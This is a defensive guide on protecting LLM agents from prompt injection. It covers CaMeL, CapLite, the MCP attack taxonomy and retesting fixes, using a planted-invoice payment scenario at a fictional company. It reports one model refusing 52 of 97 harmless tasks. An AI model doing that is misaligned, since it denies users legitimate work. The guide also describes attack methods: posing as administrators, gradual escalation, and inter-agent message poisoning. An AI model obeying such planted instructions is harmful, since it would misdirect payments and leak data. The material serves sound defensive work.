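CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps the text of an email from choosing the agent's actions. It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan one model has written. Based on the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a request to pay a supplier's latest invoice would work like this:

1. **The privileged model writes the plan.** It sees the clerk's request and the tool documentation, but no mail. Its plan is a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and prepares a transfer.
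2. **The interpreter fetches the invoice.** The text goes to a second model, the quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. **The quarantined model extracts the values.** It returns an amount and an account number for the program to use.
4. **The interpreter labels the values.** Each label records where a value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they aren't the access tokens that Hardy had in mind.
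5. **A policy checks the call.** Ordinary code examines the labels before the payments tool runs, and allows or refuses the transfer.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can make the quarantined model return a false account number, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policy has to catch the false number. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that forbids sending money when the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. At Aldermoor, this rule would block payment of every genuine invoice as well as the fraudulent one, because the amount always comes from a supplier. A more practical policy would take the account number from the finance records and compare the amount with the purchase order.

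CaMeL's protection makes agents much less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested systems in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Small models do worse because they often can't write a working program. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the models completed just 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as many tokens.

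CaMeL also suits some tasks badly because it plans before it reads. If the clerk says, "Follow the supplier's instructions for returning this pump," the agent can't know the steps until it has read the instructions. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such tasks context-dependent and argue that most benchmarks leave them out, which makes isolating designs look more useful than they are. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and speed.

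CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. A malicious instruction in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the details to an outside address. All three agents ran CaMeL, but without policies, and a policy on recipients might have stopped the email. The researchers fixed the problem by having agents send data separately from instructions, so that the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model.

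At Aldermoor, the privileged model reads the tool documentation as trusted text, so the currency tool's developer could still influence the plan through the tool's description. To close this simpler gap, Aldermoor would have to write the description itself.

Xu and colleagues propose a stricter design, CapLite, which allows a change only if the user's request itself contains the recipient, amount and other details that determine its effect. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of its tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without a defence. If a detail is missing from the request, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. "Pay the latest invoice" contains neither an amount nor an account, so Aldermoor's clerk would again be approving details from an email.

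### The case for training and filters

NVIDIA argues that controls outside the model should come first. Its testers often found that developers relied on written instructions telling the agent to avoid dangerous behaviour. Developers sometimes added a second model to judge the agent's input or output, but that model can make the same kind of mistake as the first. The testers got past these defences by claiming to be administrators, by leading the agent on gradually, and by hiding harmful steps in legitimate work such as installing software.

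This is a good argument against relying on the model alone, but trained resistance still helps. NVIDIA's testers lost time when agents refused requests, because the testers had to restart or manipulate the session. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend training on simulated attacks and filtering for injected instructions, as part of several overlapping layers of defense.

Results for undefended agents support this. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5. None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5. These were fixed attacks, and the researchers warn that adaptive attackers might do better. But companies also receive crude attacks, and a model that resists most of them leaves fewer for the other controls to stop.

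Training can also reduce an agent's usefulness. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because it classified the setting as a security test. More capable models aren't necessarily safer either. In two families of open-weight models that Xu and colleagues tested, more attacks succeeded against the larger models.

Models and filters can help where fixed rules can't. A rule can restrict whom the agent writes to, but it can't easily detect a false promise in an email to a genuine supplier. CapLite, for instance, doesn't restrict the text of a message. But Aldermoor can write an exact rule for a payment, so it should use that rule and treat the model's resistance as extra protection.

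### Which attacks lack a defence, and who could supply one

Some weaknesses persist because nobody is clearly responsible for them. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, April 2026) compares 49 attacks on MCP systems with 13 existing defences. It assigns each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest and names a second part as a fallback. For a rug pull, the first part is the registry that lists the tool. The registry can examine only what the publisher submits, so the host has to catch any later change in the tool's behaviour.

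The study found no defence among the 13 for the attacks in this table. The last column applies the findings to Aldermoor.

| Attack | Who could act first | What Aldermoor could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redirecting the agent's sequence of tool calls | Host developer | Fix the order of steps for payments |
| Exhausting resources with excessive tool calls | Host developer | Cap the calls and cost of each task |
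| Sending a harmful binary file to the host | Host developer | Accept only the file types it needs |
| Poisoning messages between agents | Operator of the connection | Nothing yet, since it has one agent |
| Giving two tools the same typed command | Developer of the client software | Reject duplicate names |
| Promoting a malicious tool with deceptive claims | Registry | Check the publisher and the code |

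An attack with an empty row may still have a defence outside the 13, such as CaMeL, which addresses the first attack directly. Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged whether a product was in a position to stop an attack but didn't measure whether it did, so a filled row doesn't prove protection.

Their percentages also need to be read with care, because the tables and text are inconsistent. One table lists the product ToolHive as covering every registry attack, but another lists no product that covers deceptive promotion, which is also a registry attack. According to the text, only one product protects the network connection, but the table lists three. The assignment of responsibility is more useful than the percentages. The host developer is responsible for defending against half of the attacks in the table above, so Aldermoor should ask its host's vendor about them before it buys another scanner.

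### Retesting two possible fixes

Suppose the red team's planted invoice has led to an approved transfer to the canary account. Aldermoor considers two fixes. One changes the approval prompt to warn that the company has never paid this account. The other makes the payments server refuse any transfer that goes to an account finance hasn't verified or that would take the agent's payments to one supplier above €10,000 in a week.

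In a retest, the team first runs the original attack without the fix, on the original model version, tool list and permissions. If the attack no longer works, perhaps because the model has changed, its failure with the fix in place doesn't show that the fix works. The team then applies the fix, repeats the attack, rewords it and tries other entry points. Repeating only the original attack can miss other routes. Elad Meged found a new one after each of Anthropic's repairs.

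The team should also attack the fix. Xu and colleagues did this with CapLite by writing two attacks against its design. In one, a planted record matched the user's description of the item they wanted. Neither attack worked, which is stronger evidence for CapLite than another run of a standard benchmark would be.

| Test | Better warning | Limit in the payments server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original invoice | Count how many clerks now refuse | The server should refuse every time |
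| New wording | The email explains why the account is new | Wording should make no difference |
| New entry point | A direct call to the server may bypass the prompt | The limit should also apply to a direct call |
| Attack on the fix | Show many harmless warnings first | Split the payment, send two at once, or try to change the list of verified accounts |
| Ordinary work | Count genuine payments that clerks refuse | Count genuine payments that the server delays |

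The warning is much harder to test. Clerks who took part in the first exercise know the trick, so the team needs enough other people to give a useful estimate. Even a good result may not last, because users can develop consent fatigue, which NVIDIA also warns about.

The team can test the limit without a model or a clerk by sending the server hundreds of transfers just below, at and above the threshold. If even one forbidden transfer gets through, the server has a bug that a programmer can fix. The most important test is trying to change the list of verified accounts. If the agent's service account can edit supplier records, an attacker could have the agent replace a supplier's account number and then pay the new account. Aldermoor would have to remove that permission for the limit to be effective.

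Checking that the agent can still do its ordinary work matters just as much. When Xu and colleagues tested a defence called DRIFT, no attack succeeded on four models, but those agents completed fewer than 10% of their tasks while under attack. Aldermoor could replay last month's genuine payments on the copy, including a new supplier, a real change of bank and an unusually large invoice. The limit will delay all three until finance has checked them. If that means a few phone calls a month, the extra work is reasonable, but a company that pays new freelancers every day might need a different rule.

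Even with the server's limit, an attacker could have the agent pay a genuine supplier up to €10,000 a week for goods that nobody ordered, although Aldermoor could probably get that money back. The limit is still the better fix because it holds when the model and the clerk are both deceived. The warning would be more useful to the finance employee who verifies new accounts and sees fewer requests than the clerk.

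Aldermoor needs to repeat a test when something the test depends on changes. A model update could change how the agent treats a planted invoice, so the team should replay the stored attacks against the copy before the update goes live. When somebody adds a tool or edits a description, the team should replay the attacks again and check the attack graph for new routes. The limit's own tests don't depend on the model, and the team can rerun them when somebody changes the payments server, the verified list or the service account's permissions. A new prompt design requires new trials with people. If a retest fails, the IT department should be able to return to the last version that passed, as the six agencies recommend.

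### What a finding report should contain

A finding report has to let one person decide what to fix and another repeat the test months later. "The agent is vulnerable to prompt injection" helps neither of them. An illustrative report on the planted invoice might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Harm | A payment to a fraudster, limited only by the supplier's usual invoice size |
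| Starting position | Outside correspondent, with one blocked email delivered as a leg-up |
| Attack path | Email, agent's context, false account in the transfer, clerk's approval |
| Conditions | Dates, model version, instructions, tool list, permissions and active safeguards |
| Result | Agent prepared the transfer in 4 of 40 attempts on the copy, and the one live attempt succeeded |
| Comparison | No wrong accounts in 40 attempts with a clean invoice |
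| Evidence | Tool calls, finance record and the prompt as the clerk saw it |
| Cause | The payments server accepts any account number |
| Fix and owner | Server-enforced limit, head of finance, with a deadline |
| Expected cost | New accounts wait up to one working day |
| Retest | Cases to run, results that count as a pass, and changes that require a repeat |
| Remaining risk | Unwanted payments to verified suppliers, accepted by the head of finance until a stated date |

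The report should mark any step that the team assumed instead of testing. In this example, because of the leg-up, the team hasn't shown that the email would get past the filter. The payments server still needs fixing, but this uncertainty affects how urgently Aldermoor has to act.

The report should name a cause that somebody can change. Writing "the clerk approved a false payment" would lead to more training, while writing "the prompt showed only information from the attacker" would lead to a better prompt or a check in the server. The exact text of the planted invoice belongs in a separate file with restricted access, because the testers will need it again and most readers won't.
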